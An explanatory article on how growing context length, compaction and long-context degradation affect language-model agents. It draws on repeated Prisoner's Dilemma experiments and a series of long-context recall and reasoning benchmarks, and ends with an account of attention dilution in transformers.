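# How Long Contexts Change the Behaviour of AI Agents Late in a Run

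## What builds up in an agent's context during a long run

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, chooses the actions. The program prompts the model for the next action, carries it out (a web search, a command, a move in a game), adds the result to a running record and repeats the process. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents more briefly as language models autonomously using tools in a loop. A run is one continuous episode of this process, from first step to last.

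An agent's context gets longer with every step of a run, and language models recall and reason less reliably as their context grows. So an agent may behave differently at step 400 than it did at step 10. It may fail to keep a promise, or misjudge a partner whose behaviour hasn't changed. But an agent may also change course late in a run for good reasons, and telling these cases apart starts with examining what the model reads at each step.

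### How the program builds each prompt

The model keeps nothing between calls. OpenAI describes each text generation request to its models as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes a similar default, in which the developer sends the full conversation history with every request. An agent seems to remember something from earlier in the run only because the surrounding program has put it back in the model's input.

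Both companies also offer a mode in which their servers store the conversation, so the developer sends only what is new. Even in this mode, OpenAI bills every earlier token in the chain as input on each call.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the prompt is built in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The first prompt contains, in order, a system message, definitions of the tools the model may use, a set of instructions, a note on permissions, any standing instructions from the user, a description of the working folder and the user's request. The software converts all this into tokens, integers that each stand for a word or a piece of a word, and the model produces new tokens in reply. Those tokens form either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. After a tool call, the program adds the request and the tool's output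 to the prompt and runs the model again. The loop stops when the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool call.

Codex avoids editing earlier parts of the prompt so that each prompt is an exact prefix of the next, which lets the service reuse its computation for the unchanged part. When a setting such as the working folder changes during a run, Codex appends a new message where it can and leaves the outdated one in place. The prompt of a long run is therefore a chronological record that contains both outdated and current statements. The user's original goal stays near the top, so each action adds more text between that goal and the model's next output.

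The model also has no independent way to check this record. Anthropic points out that developers can write the earlier replies themselves, and the model will continue from them as if they were its own. In experiments, researchers can therefore give a model a record of 300 rounds that nobody played, and vary its length without changing the kind of partner it describes.

### Context windows and compaction

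The context is all the text a model reads before it produces its next output, and the context window is the largest context the model accepts. Instructions, tool definitions, messages and tool results all count towards the window, and so does the model's own output, including any reasoning it writes before answering. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a window of 1 million tokens for the company's newer models and 200,000 for the others. If the input alone exceeds the window, the service returns an error.

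A model can use text badly even when the text fits in its context window. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, and calls this context rot. A more neutral name is long-context degradation, which means a fall in recall or reasoning as the context grows but still fits in the window.

Some of what an agent writes can be removed from its context. By default, Anthropic's service keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the context for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, but removes it for earlier ones. An agent built on one of those earlier models can see what it did thirty steps ago but not why, and it loses any plan it stated only in its reasoning.

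Long runs lose older context through compaction, which replaces it with a summary or deletes it to save space. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a summary that Claude writes in place of the older turns, with an option to keep the most recent turns word for word. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes tool-result clearing, which deletes old tool results once the conversation passes a set size. OpenAI also compacts automatically once the context crosses a threshold (200,000 tokens in its example). It replaces the old material with encrypted content that isn't meant for people to read, so a researcher studying the run afterwards can't simply look up which facts survived.

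Compaction can also begin late in a test without anyone choosing that timing. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, publishes an evaluation framework that by default starts automatic compaction when the context window is 90 per cent full. An agent in such a test reads its full record for most of the run and a shortened one after that.

The context is usually tidier in experiments with games. The researcher either includes every earlier round in the prompt (the full history) or sets a history length, the number of most recent rounds the model can see.

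### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Much of the evidence on late changes in behaviour comes from one game, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It suits the purpose because a whole round fits on one line of text and every move is either cooperative or not. Two players, who can't communicate, choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, used these payoffs, with the agent's points first and the partner's second:

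| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists write the general condition as $T > R > P > S$, where $T$ is the temptation to defect (5 points), $R$ is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), $P$ is the punishment for mutual defection (1), and $S$ is the sucker's payoff (0). In a single round, defecting earns a player more whatever the partner does, with 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Yet if both defect, they get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

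Repetition matters because the partner can respond. Four strategies come up again and again:

- Always cooperate and always defect ignore the history altogether.
- Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.
- Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects once, and then defects for the rest of the game.

If an agent that has been cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner defects once and then goes back to cooperating, it scores 5 points and then 0, one point less in total than the 3 and 3 it would have scored by cooperating throughout. Against grim trigger, the same defection leads to a much larger loss. An agent that defects in round 10 of a 100-round game gains 2 points in that round, then loses at least 2 in each of the remaining 90, because the most it can now score per round is 1 point instead of 3.

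The strategies also need different amounts of the record, which matters once the record is long. Tit-for-tat needs only the last round, while grim trigger depends on whether the partner has ever defected, which could appear anywhere in the record. If the history covers only the last ten rounds, an agent trying to play grim trigger in round 16 can no longer see a defection from round 5.

The usual measure of behaviour is the cooperation rate, the share of rounds in which an agent takes the cooperative action. Fontana and colleagues repeated each game 100 times, computed how often the model cooperated in each round, and then averaged over the rounds. The round-by-round rates are more useful for studying late changes because the average can hide them. An agent that cooperates in all of the first fifty rounds and none of the last fifty has the same 50 per cent average as an agent that decides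 each round by coin toss.

Fontana and colleagues announced that their games would last 100 rounds. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so defecting in it is sensible, and a player who expects its partner to do so has some reason to defect a little earlier too. Defection near a known end is therefore weak evidence that anything has gone wrong with the model.

### How fast the record grows

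The history lines in these experiments are short. One line in the game prompt from *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) begins "Round 1: You played action B, and Player 1 played action B" and ends with a brief sentence giving the agent's payoff, 7.9 points. The line has 20 words and 102 characters. Counting each word, digit and punctuation mark as one token gives 26 tokens, or a few more if the spaces before the digits count separately, so 30 tokens per round is a reasonable estimate. The exact number depends on the model, since models divide text into tokens differently.

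At that rate, 80 rounds take about 2,400 tokens and 500 rounds about 15,000. The 500-round game produces about 10,000 words of nearly identical sentences, but these fill only 7.5 per cent of a 200,000-token window and 1.5 per cent of a 1-million-token window. A bare game of this kind would need more than 6,000 rounds to fill even the smaller window. If a current model with such a window plays differently in round 500, the cause is not a full window.

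Runs with tools, messages and written reasoning grow much faster. If each of the same 500 rounds also added 400 tokens of reasoning and a 100-token message, and all of it stayed in the record, the total would be 265,000 tokens. Bolin notes that a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls for a single request; 300 calls that each return 2,000 tokens would add 600,000. The fixed opening of the prompt soon becomes a small part of the whole. In an illustration from Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, the coding agent Claude Code has a system prompt of 4,200 tokens in a 200,000-token window.

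Reports of very long runs often give the total number of tokens used, which is a different quantity from the length of the context. If the fixed part of the prompt has $F$ tokens and each step adds $g$, the prompt at step $n$ has

$$L_n = F + g(n-1)$$

tokens, while the total that the model reads over $N$ steps is

$$NF + \frac{gN(N-1)}{2}.$$

An agent may process millions of tokens over a run without ever having a long context. When each prompt includes the full history, prompt length grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the total number of tokens processed grows with the square of the number of steps. A 500-round game that adds 30 tokens per round, excluding the rules, totals about 3.7 million tokens, although no single prompt exceeds 15,000. The gap can be far wider when older history is dropped. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which simulates a vending-machine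 business, most runs consumed around 25 million tokens, but in most of the experiments the model saw only the last 30,000 tokens of history at any step.

### Why an agent may act differently late in a run

The agent may have learned from its partner's past moves. If the partner has defected ten times in a row, the agent is right to stop relying on it to cooperate. This is in-context learning, in which the agent correctly uses the evidence in its context to change its behaviour, while the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training that determine its output) stay the same. More history should make such an agent play better.

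The model may also have all the evidence in its context but use it badly. It may overlook a line, miscount, or give an early promise less weight than it did when the promise was recent. This can be tested by putting the same facts in a short prompt and checking whether the change in behaviour goes away.

The evidence may instead have left the context, because the program compacted the record or showed the model only the latest rounds. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose details that only later turn out to matter. The model may then reason correctly about what remains and still break a commitment that is no longer in its context.

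The same behaviour late in a run can have different causes. For example, an agent that cooperates in round 70 with a partner who betrayed it in round 5 may have forgiven the partner because of sixty good rounds, may have missed the line about round 5, or may no longer have that line in its prompt.

The set-up of an experiment can sometimes rule out some explanations for a change in behaviour. Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model from Meta, play 100 rounds against a partner that always defected. Within five to ten rounds the model was defecting steadily, as it would if it were learning. With the full history in its prompt, however, it soon began to cooperate again, and after round 50 it always cooperated. When the prompt showed only the ten most recent rounds, the model kept defecting to the end. The model had no new evidence to justify returning to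 cooperation. It probably hadn't lost any earlier evidence either, since fifty rounds take only about 1,500 tokens and Llama 2 accepts about 4,000. The most plausible explanation is that it used the record poorly. Fontana and colleagues suggest that the model was weak at drawing conclusions from long prompts and fell back on a built-in preference for cooperation. Such a preference is part of a model's default behaviour, which is what it tends to do when the history has little influence on its choice.

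That result comes from only one of the three models tested, and an old one. In the same experiment, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 behaved much the same with ten rounds of history as with the full history. Current models accept contexts hundreds of times longer than Llama 2 could, and it is still unclear how much of the change in their behaviour late in a run comes from using a long record badly.

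## How recall and reasoning decline as the context grows

How badly models use long text in general partly determines how much of a late change in an agent's behaviour comes from poor use of the record. Researchers have measured this since 2023, mostly with essays, search results and lists of random words, because with such texts they know the right answer in advance and can add thousands of tokens without changing it. The first tests checked only whether a model could find one sentence. Later tests made the sentence harder to find, and one group removed the search to test whether length alone worsens performance.

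### Finding one sentence

Greg Kamradt published the needle-in-a-haystack test in 2023. The tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model a question that the needle answers. Kamradt used essays by the investor Paul Graham as the haystack, and his needle recommended eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park on a sunny day. The tester repeats the question with different haystack lengths and needle depths to produce a grid of scores.

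Even small models can pass this test. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes an open model that, by the end of its training, found the needle at every depth in texts of up to 34,000 tokens. But passing shows little more than an ability to match words, because the needle repeats distinctive words from the question. An agent looking for the round in which its partner first defected can't rely on distinctive words, because the lines of a game record are nearly identical.

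### Where in the context the fact stands

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured how accuracy changed when they moved the passage containing the answer to different positions in the prompt. They used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Each prompt contained 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages of at most 100 tokens. Only one passage held the answer, and the rest were distractors, passages on a related subject that don't answer the question. Reordering the passages doesn't change the right answer, so any difference in accuracy is a position effect, meaning that how well the model uses a fact depends on where it appears in the prompt.

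GPT-3.5 Turbo, in the version with a 16,000-token window, answered these percentages correctly:

| Passages (approximate tokens) | Answer in first passage | Answer halfway through | Answer in last passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1,500) | 76.9 | 61.0 | 62.5 |
| 20 (2,900) | 75.7 | 54.1 | 63.1 |
| 30 (4,400) | 73.4 | 50.9 | 63.7 |

Accuracy was highest when the answer was near the start or end of the prompt and lowest when it was in the middle. With no passages, the model got 56.0 per cent right from what it had learned in training, and it did worse than that when given 30 passages with the answer in the middle. Going from 10 passages to 30 lowered accuracy by ten percentage points when the answer was in the middle, by 3.5 points when it was at the start, and not at all when it was at the end. The longest of these prompts was only about as long as the record of 150 rounds of a bare game.

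Position affected accuracy differently in other models. Claude 1.3's accuracy stayed between 55 and 60 per cent wherever the answer appeared among 30 passages, while the smallest Llama 2 model was more accurate only when the answer was near the end. Liu and colleagues also replaced the passages with pairs of random identifiers and asked for the identifier paired with a given one. With 300 pairs, Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect, while GPT-3.5 Turbo fell to 45.6 per cent in the worst position. Stating the given identifier before the list as well as after it raised GPT-3.5 Turbo to 100 per cent, but the same change hardly helped with the Wikipedia questions.

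The start of the context loses its advantage at greater lengths. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens and placed the fact at six evenly spaced depths. The models it tested generally used the most recent text best. In long inputs, they often used a fact in the middle better than one at the start, although Llama 3 still tended to favour the beginning. So for most of these models, the top of a long prompt is a poor place to put an agent's original goal.

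Training can reduce the position effect. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes a version of Mistral 7B that was trained further on questions whose answers could lie anywhere in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. After this training, its accuracy fell far less when the answer was in the middle. By July 2025, some tests no longer showed the effect. For *Context Rot* (2025), Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, at eight input lengths across each model's context window. They put the needle in 11 positions and found no notable difference between them.

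Chroma did find a position effect in another task. Models had to copy a series of up to 10,000 repetitions of one word with a single different word among them, such as one "apples" among thousands of "apple". They put the different word in the right place most often when it came near the beginning, and this advantage grew with the length of the series. A model may therefore show a position effect in one task but not in another. Unlike the needle task, copying requires an output as long as the input, so the decline in this task reflects the length of both.

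### Several facts, chains and counts

Agents often have to combine facts as well as find them. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tests both with 13 tasks. Some hide several needles, or surround one needle with similar ones. In variable tracking, the text contains scattered statements such as "X2 = X1" and "X3 = X2", and the model must list every variable that ends up with a given value. In two other tasks, the model must find the most frequent words in a long list. In the rest, it must answer questions using a few relevant paragraphs placed among many irrelevant ones.

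Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models on 500 examples of each task at six lengths. They chose tasks that most models could already do at 4,000 tokens, so high scores at that length are there by design. These are some of the averages over all 13 tasks, in per cent:

| Model | Claimed window | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million | 96.7 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 94.4 |
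| GPT-4 | 128,000 | 96.6 | 93.2 | 87.0 | 81.2 |
| GLM4 (9B) | 1 million | 94.7 | 89.9 | 86.7 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 128,000 | 96.5 | 94.8 | 88.4 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2 (72B) | 128,000 | 96.9 | 94.1 | 79.8 | 53.7 |

Four of these five models declined clearly within their own context windows. All 17 models had claimed windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only ten scored above 85.6 per cent at that length, the score of the much weaker Llama 2 7B at 4,000 tokens. Some of the most dramatic results in *RULER* are less relevant because they come from lengths beyond a model's claimed window. Mistral 7B, for example, fell to 13.8 per cent at 128,000 tokens, four times its claimed limit.

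As contexts grew, models made different kinds of errors as well as more of them. Hsieh and colleagues examined Yi-34B, an open model with a 200,000-token window. In one word-counting task at 128,000 tokens, over 80 per cent of its output was text copied from the worked example at the top of the prompt, which never happened with short lists. When several values belonged to one key, it often repeated a value instead of giving the full set. Mistral 7B sometimes named "the", "an" and "a" as the most frequent words regardless of the list. On document questions, Yi's accuracy fell towards its score with no documents. In these last two failures, the models seem to have reverted to patterns learned in training, much as Llama 2 did when it returned to cooperation.

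*RULER* doesn't break down its results by position, and Hsieh and colleagues warn that they couldn't verify how well its artificial tasks predict performance on realistic ones.

Length generally does more harm when there are more facts to find. In *Needle Threading* (2024), models looked up between 1 and 25 keys in a long list. Accuracy fell more steeply with length when they looked up several keys than when they looked up one, and several models dropped below 20 per cent near the limits of their context windows. GPT-4o remained almost perfect, but it did badly in *Sequential-NIAH* (2025), in which a model must extract several facts and list them in the right order. Its accuracy dropped with length even more than Llama 3.3's did, and it scored below the smaller GPT-4o mini. Facts that had to be put in chronological order were especially hard. That is discouraging for agents, which need the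 order of events to distinguish a partner that defected early and then cooperated from one that did the reverse, because both have the same totals.

### Facts in other words, and near misses

In the tests so far, the model can often find the needle by looking for words from the question. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes this help by using needles that share almost no words with the question. One question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle is a remark that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki and infer that Yuki has been to the city.

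Small open models still do poorly on this test. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives accuracies for two of them, both on NoLiMa and on a more ordinary question-answering task called QA-1:

| Model and test | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 |
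| Qwen2.5-7B, QA-1 | 86.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, QA-1 | 85.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 |

At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B had lost about a tenth of its score on the ordinary questions and more than half on NoLiMa. The proposed method, which changes how the model handles positions in the text, raised its NoLiMa score to 56.5 per cent at 4,000 tokens, but the score still fell to 29.1 per cent at 32,000.

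Chroma objects that NoLiMa tests two abilities together, since 72.4 per cent of its pairs require outside knowledge. That is a fair objection to the absolute scores, because a model may never have learned that Kiasma is in Helsinki. It doesn't explain the decline, though, because a model's outside knowledge is the same at 32,000 tokens as at 4,000.

Chroma's own experiment avoids the problem. The researchers wrote eight needles for each question. All eight answered it, some in wording close to the question and others more vaguely. At short lengths, the models did well even with the vague needles. As the haystack grew, accuracy fell faster for the vague needles than for the close ones. Only the amount of irrelevant text had changed, so vagueness alone can't explain the fall.

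Distractors, sentences that resemble the answer but don't answer the question, also did more harm in longer texts. One question was about the best writing advice the writer got from a college classmate. Its distractors were about a college professor's advice, the classmate's worst advice, a high-school classmate's advice, and advice the writer no longer thought was the best. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and some were consistently more harmful than others. The Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while the GPT models were the most likely to confidently give a wrong one.

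The arrangement of the irrelevant text also mattered. Chroma compared ordinary essays with the same essays after shuffling their sentences. All 18 models did better with the shuffled version, even though an out-of-place needle might be expected to stand out more in coherent text. Chroma has no explanation for this. Two contexts of equal length can therefore differ in difficulty for the same model, even when the fact and the question are identical.

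Chroma's findings warrant some caution because the company makes retrieval software, which selects a few relevant passages to put in a prompt, so it gains if customers believe that long prompts work badly. But it has published its code, and its main findings match those of researchers who have no such product.

### Losses when the model can recite the evidence

A model that gives a wrong answer after reading a long text may have missed the relevant fact, or it may have found the fact and then reasoned badly. Chroma tested models on 306 questions about earlier conversations, once with a full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All models did much better on the short version. When asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't contain the dates,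 although it did. The test can't separate failures of search from failures of reasoning, because models had to search the full history but not the short version.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to make the evidence as easy as possible for the model to find. They split each of a set of short problems into the question and the evidence needed to answer it. They put the evidence in one piece at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with filler in between to reach the desired length. The problems came from three standard tests: GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions) and HumanEval (programming). They also added a very simple task, VarSum, in which the prompt gives the values of 50 variables and the model adds up three of them.

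In a separate run, researchers told the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and accepted only exact matches. With 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly, the same number as with no filler. Its accuracy in answering them still fell by 24.2 points, from 63.2 to 39.0 per cent. Guessing among four options would give 25 per cent, so the model lost well over half of its advantage over guessing.

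Llama had already lost 21.4 of those 24.2 points at 7,500 tokens of filler. A game that adds 30 tokens per round reaches that length after 250 rounds.

The abstract reports losses of between 13.9 and 85 per cent across models and tasks. The detailed results are in percentage points. With 30,000 tokens of essays, the smallest loss is 12.3 points, for Llama on GSM8K, and the largest is 85 points, for Llama on VarSum, where its score falls from 96 to 11 per cent.

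On MMLU, Mistral 7B's accuracy fell by 20.3 points, but its rate of exact recitation fell by 28.9 points, so failure to find the text could explain the lost accuracy. The tasks where recitation held up give clearer evidence that reasoning declined. On VarSum, Mistral recited 99 per cent of the problems exactly at 30,000 tokens, while its accuracy fell from 68 per cent to 2. On HumanEval, its recitation improved with length, but the share of problems it solved fell from 34.8 per cent to zero.

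Du and colleagues then removed other possible causes. Essays might distract the model, so they used blank spaces as filler instead. Next they masked the filler, which means that they prevented the model from attending to it at all. The model could then use only the evidence and the question, as in the short version, but the two were still 30,000 positions apart. Finally they put the blank space before the evidence, so that the evidence stood right next to the question. These are the changes in accuracy at 30,000 tokens of filler, in percentage points:

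| Model and task | Essays between evidence and question | Spaces between them | Masked filler between them | Spaces before both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, VarSum | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −20.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −7.1 |
| Llama, MMLU | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −19.4 |
| Llama, HumanEval | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −18.3 |
| Mistral, VarSum | −66.0 | −28.0 | −34.0 | −17.0 |
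| Mistral, GSM8K | −34.2 | −30.0 | −15.1 | −7.9 |
| Mistral, MMLU | −20.3 | −14.0 | −11.8 | −10.1 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | −34.8 | −11.0 | −7.9 | −9.8 |

Every entry in the table is a loss, which is good evidence that length can do harm even without distracting content. Length's share of the total harm varies. Llama lost about 20 points on MMLU regardless of what the filler was or where it was placed. On VarSum, however, a loss of 85 points shrank to 20 once the essays were gone and the evidence was next to the question, so most of that loss came from the words of the essays or from the distance between the evidence and the question. Small differences in the table mean little because Du and colleagues ran each experiment once, and even the scores without filler varied by up to about six points between set-ups.

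A model that can copy a passage when told to may still fail to use it properly when solving a problem, so perfect recitation doesn't prove that retrieval was perfect during problem-solving. The masking experiment largely answers this objection, at least for distraction, since the masked model had nothing else to use. Explaining why distance and position matter in themselves requires looking inside the transformer, the type of network behind these models.

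The commercial models held up much better. Du and colleagues tested three of them, with blank spaces between the evidence and the question. Each cell gives the score without filler, and then the change at 30,000 tokens:

| Model | VarSum | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0 (0.0) | 87.8 (−7.0) | 82.4 (−1.0) | 68.3 (−3.1) |
| Gemini 2.0 | 100.0 (0.0) | 83.2 (+6.2) | 81.9 (−3.9) | 86.0 (−1.8) |
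| Claude Sonnet | unclear | 95.3 (−6.0) | 82.2 (−67.6) | 90.2 (−4.8) |

GPT-4o and Gemini's scores did not fall on the task where the small models' scores collapsed, and Gemini's mathematics score rose. The Claude figures should be read with caution because the paper calls the model Claude 3.5 in one place and 3.7 in another, and its VarSum results for Claude are identical to its HumanEval results, which looks like a copying mistake. A loss of 67.6 points on MMLU would also leave Claude at 14.6 per cent, well below the score expected from guessing. Claude probably often refused to answer or failed to answer in the required form, since merely getting worse at the questions wouldn't lower its score that far.

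Du and colleagues didn't run the recitation test on these three models, because the models sometimes refuse to recite long inputs. The evidence for the claim that accuracy falls despite perfect recall therefore comes only from two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

Du and colleagues propose a remedy that also tests their explanation. The model first recites the relevant evidence, then solves the problem from a new, short prompt that contains only the recitation. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's GSM8K score from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent. GPT-4o gained less because it had lost less. Its score on the harder of two question-answering tasks from *RULER* rose from 68.4 to 72.4 per cent at 32,000 tokens and from 63.2 to 65.4 per cent at 128,000. The method depends on accurate recitation, which is hard when the evidence is scattered through the text.

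*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) still attributes most of the decline to difficulty finding the relevant evidence. It tests models with NoLiMa needles in texts of 10,000 to 1 million characters and requires them to cite the sentence that supports their answer. Its disagreement with Du and colleagues may be smaller than it looks, because NoLiMa needles are designed to be hard to find, whereas Du and colleagues designed their evidence to be easy to find, so each test exposes a different weakness.

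### Frontier models in 2026

By 2025, newer tests required models to find one item among many similar ones or to follow chains of links. In MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), the model reads a long conversation with many similar requests, such as for poems and essays, and has to reproduce the reply to a particular one, say the third. This is similar to finding one round in a long game record. In GraphWalks, the prompt lists the links of a large network, and the model has to trace them outwards from a starting point. Chroma points out that a longer GraphWalks prompt contains a bigger network, so the task gets harder as the prompt gets longer. A GraphWalks score that falls with length is therefore poor evidence of long-context degradation.

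Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, kept the length roughly constant and changed the difficulty. Their artificial prompts contain about 128,000 tokens of random words, and the model has to find five consecutive words that meet some condition. In the easiest version, the words must contain certain strings of letters. In a harder one, the five words must be in alphabetical order. Each version has 100 examples. With high reasoning effort, three commercial models scored as follows, in per cent:

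| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five words with given letters | 87 | 95 | 93 |
| Five words in alphabetical order | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| The same, plus eight scattered near misses | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| The same, with the near misses next to the target | 98 | 70 | 64 |
| Longest run in alphabetical order | 23 | 12 | 2 |

These models now have little trouble finding an item with a simple distinguishing feature, even at 128,000 tokens. All 13 of Opus's misses on the first task were refusals. The large open-weight models in the same test did worse, with MiniMax 2.7, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.5 scoring 50, 76 and 45 per cent on the first task and between 0 and 8 per cent on the second.

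Near misses remain a serious weakness. A near miss here is a run of five words that would be in order if two neighbouring words in the middle were swapped. Scattering eight of them among some 26,000 words cut the accuracy of all three commercial models to almost zero. When the same eight were placed close to the target, accuracy recovered completely. Jain and Velingker suggest that a cluster stands out, so the model can find that region first and then examine it in detail.

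Their results on real documents are less extreme and show that near misses don't always cause a collapse, even in long texts. With texts of up to 365,000 tokens, scattered near misses lowered Opus's score only from 61 to 49 per cent, and GPT-5.4's score stayed at 36 per cent.

Tasks that require the whole text are also still hard. To find the longest run, the model has to keep track of the best candidate so far and compare it with everything that follows. Opus scored 23 per cent on this task, compared with 97 per cent on finding any run of a given length. An agent that has to find its partner's longest period of cooperation faces the same kind of problem, although in a far shorter text.

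Part of the failure comes from a limit on output length. Jain and Velingker capped the output, including the reasoning, at 16,000 tokens, and most failures occurred because the model reached the cap. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4's score on the plain alphabetical task rose from 62 to 92 per cent. Its scores on the harder versions also rose but stayed below its score on the plain one. In a small trial on five problems that Opus had failed, raising the limit didn't fix the failures. On some problems it ran out again at 64,000 tokens, and on others it wrote more than 50,000 tokens and then refused to answer.

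The number of items to search matters as well as the number of tokens. Jain and Velingker used shorter words to fit 60,000 of them, instead of 26,000, into the same 128,000 tokens. GPT-5.4's score fell from 92 per cent to 10 per cent, even with the larger output limit. A record of many short rounds may therefore be harder to search than an equally long record of fewer, longer rounds.

The artificial prompts are all the same length, so these results don't show how quickly the newest models decline between, say, 5,000 and 128,000 tokens. A 500-round game of about 15,000 tokens contains many similar lines, but a model that reasons before each move can go through them one by one. Without reasoning, this is much harder. On the plain alphabetical task, Opus dropped from 97 to 25 per cent with reasoning switched off, and GPT-5.4 dropped from 62 to 2 per cent.

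## Why transformers lose track of material in a long context

Current language models are transformers, networks in which each token draws information from other tokens through an operation called attention. Several features of attention and of the training text could make material in a long context harder to use. Researchers have tested some of these proposed causes by altering a model and measuring the effect. The only evidence for others is that they fit the observed results.

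### How attention works

A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and revises the vectors in a series of layers. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value for that token. The queries and keys determine how much information one token takes from another, and the values contain that information.

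Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, write the calculation for one query $q$ and $n$ readable tokens as

$$e_i = q \cdot k_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(e_j)}, \qquad y = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i v_i,$$

where $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of token $i$. The score $e_i$ is high when the key matches the query. (Many models also divide the scores by a constant.) The middle step, softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output $y$ is the weighted sum of the values. Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

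Softmax gives every token in the context a weight above zero, so each irrelevant token takes a little weight away from the relevant ones.

### Dilution

Suppose that one relevant token scores $d$ points above each of the other $n-1$ tokens, which all have the same score. Its weight is

$$w = \frac{e^d}{e^d + n - 1},$$

and the lead it needs for a given weight is

$$d = \ln(n-1) + \ln\frac{w}{1-w}.$$

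| Tokens in context | Weight with a lead of 8 | Lead needed for a weight of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 10.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 12.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 14.9 |

To keep the same attention weight as the context becomes ten times longer, the relevant token's attention score must lead the other tokens' scores by about 2.3 more points. If the lead stays the same, the token's weight falls toward zero as the context grows, an effect known as attention dilution.

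Veličković and colleagues proved a more general version. If all scores stay within a fixed range, every token's weight must eventually shrink in proportion to $1/n$. How soon this matters depends on the spread between a head's highest and lowest scores, so they measured that spread in Google's Gemma models on about 4,000 tokens of code. The average spread in the 2-billion-parameter model was 5.7 points, which lets a head put at most about 7 per cent of its weight on one token among 4,000. The widest spread was 14.8 points, which would let a head put nearly all its weight on one token among 4,000, and about 70 per cent among a million. So dilution should affect most heads at much shorter context lengths than it affects the heads with the widest spreads.

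A small network with a single attention head, trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16, was 98.6 per cent accurate with 16 items, 53.8 per cent with 1,024 and 12.4 per cent with 16,384. Sharpening the softmax when the attention weights were too spread out raised the last figure only to 14.0 per cent. Dilution probably isn't the whole reason for the decline, because the largest items in a bigger random set are also closer in value, and the head may then give the wrong one the highest score, which sharpening can't correct.

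The one-token calculation leaves out most of what happens in a real model. A fact usually spans several tokens, and many irrelevant tokens score far below the average. A model also has many heads, some of which may learn to separate relevant from irrelevant text sharply. Early layers can also mark a passage as important, so later layers can pick it out more easily.

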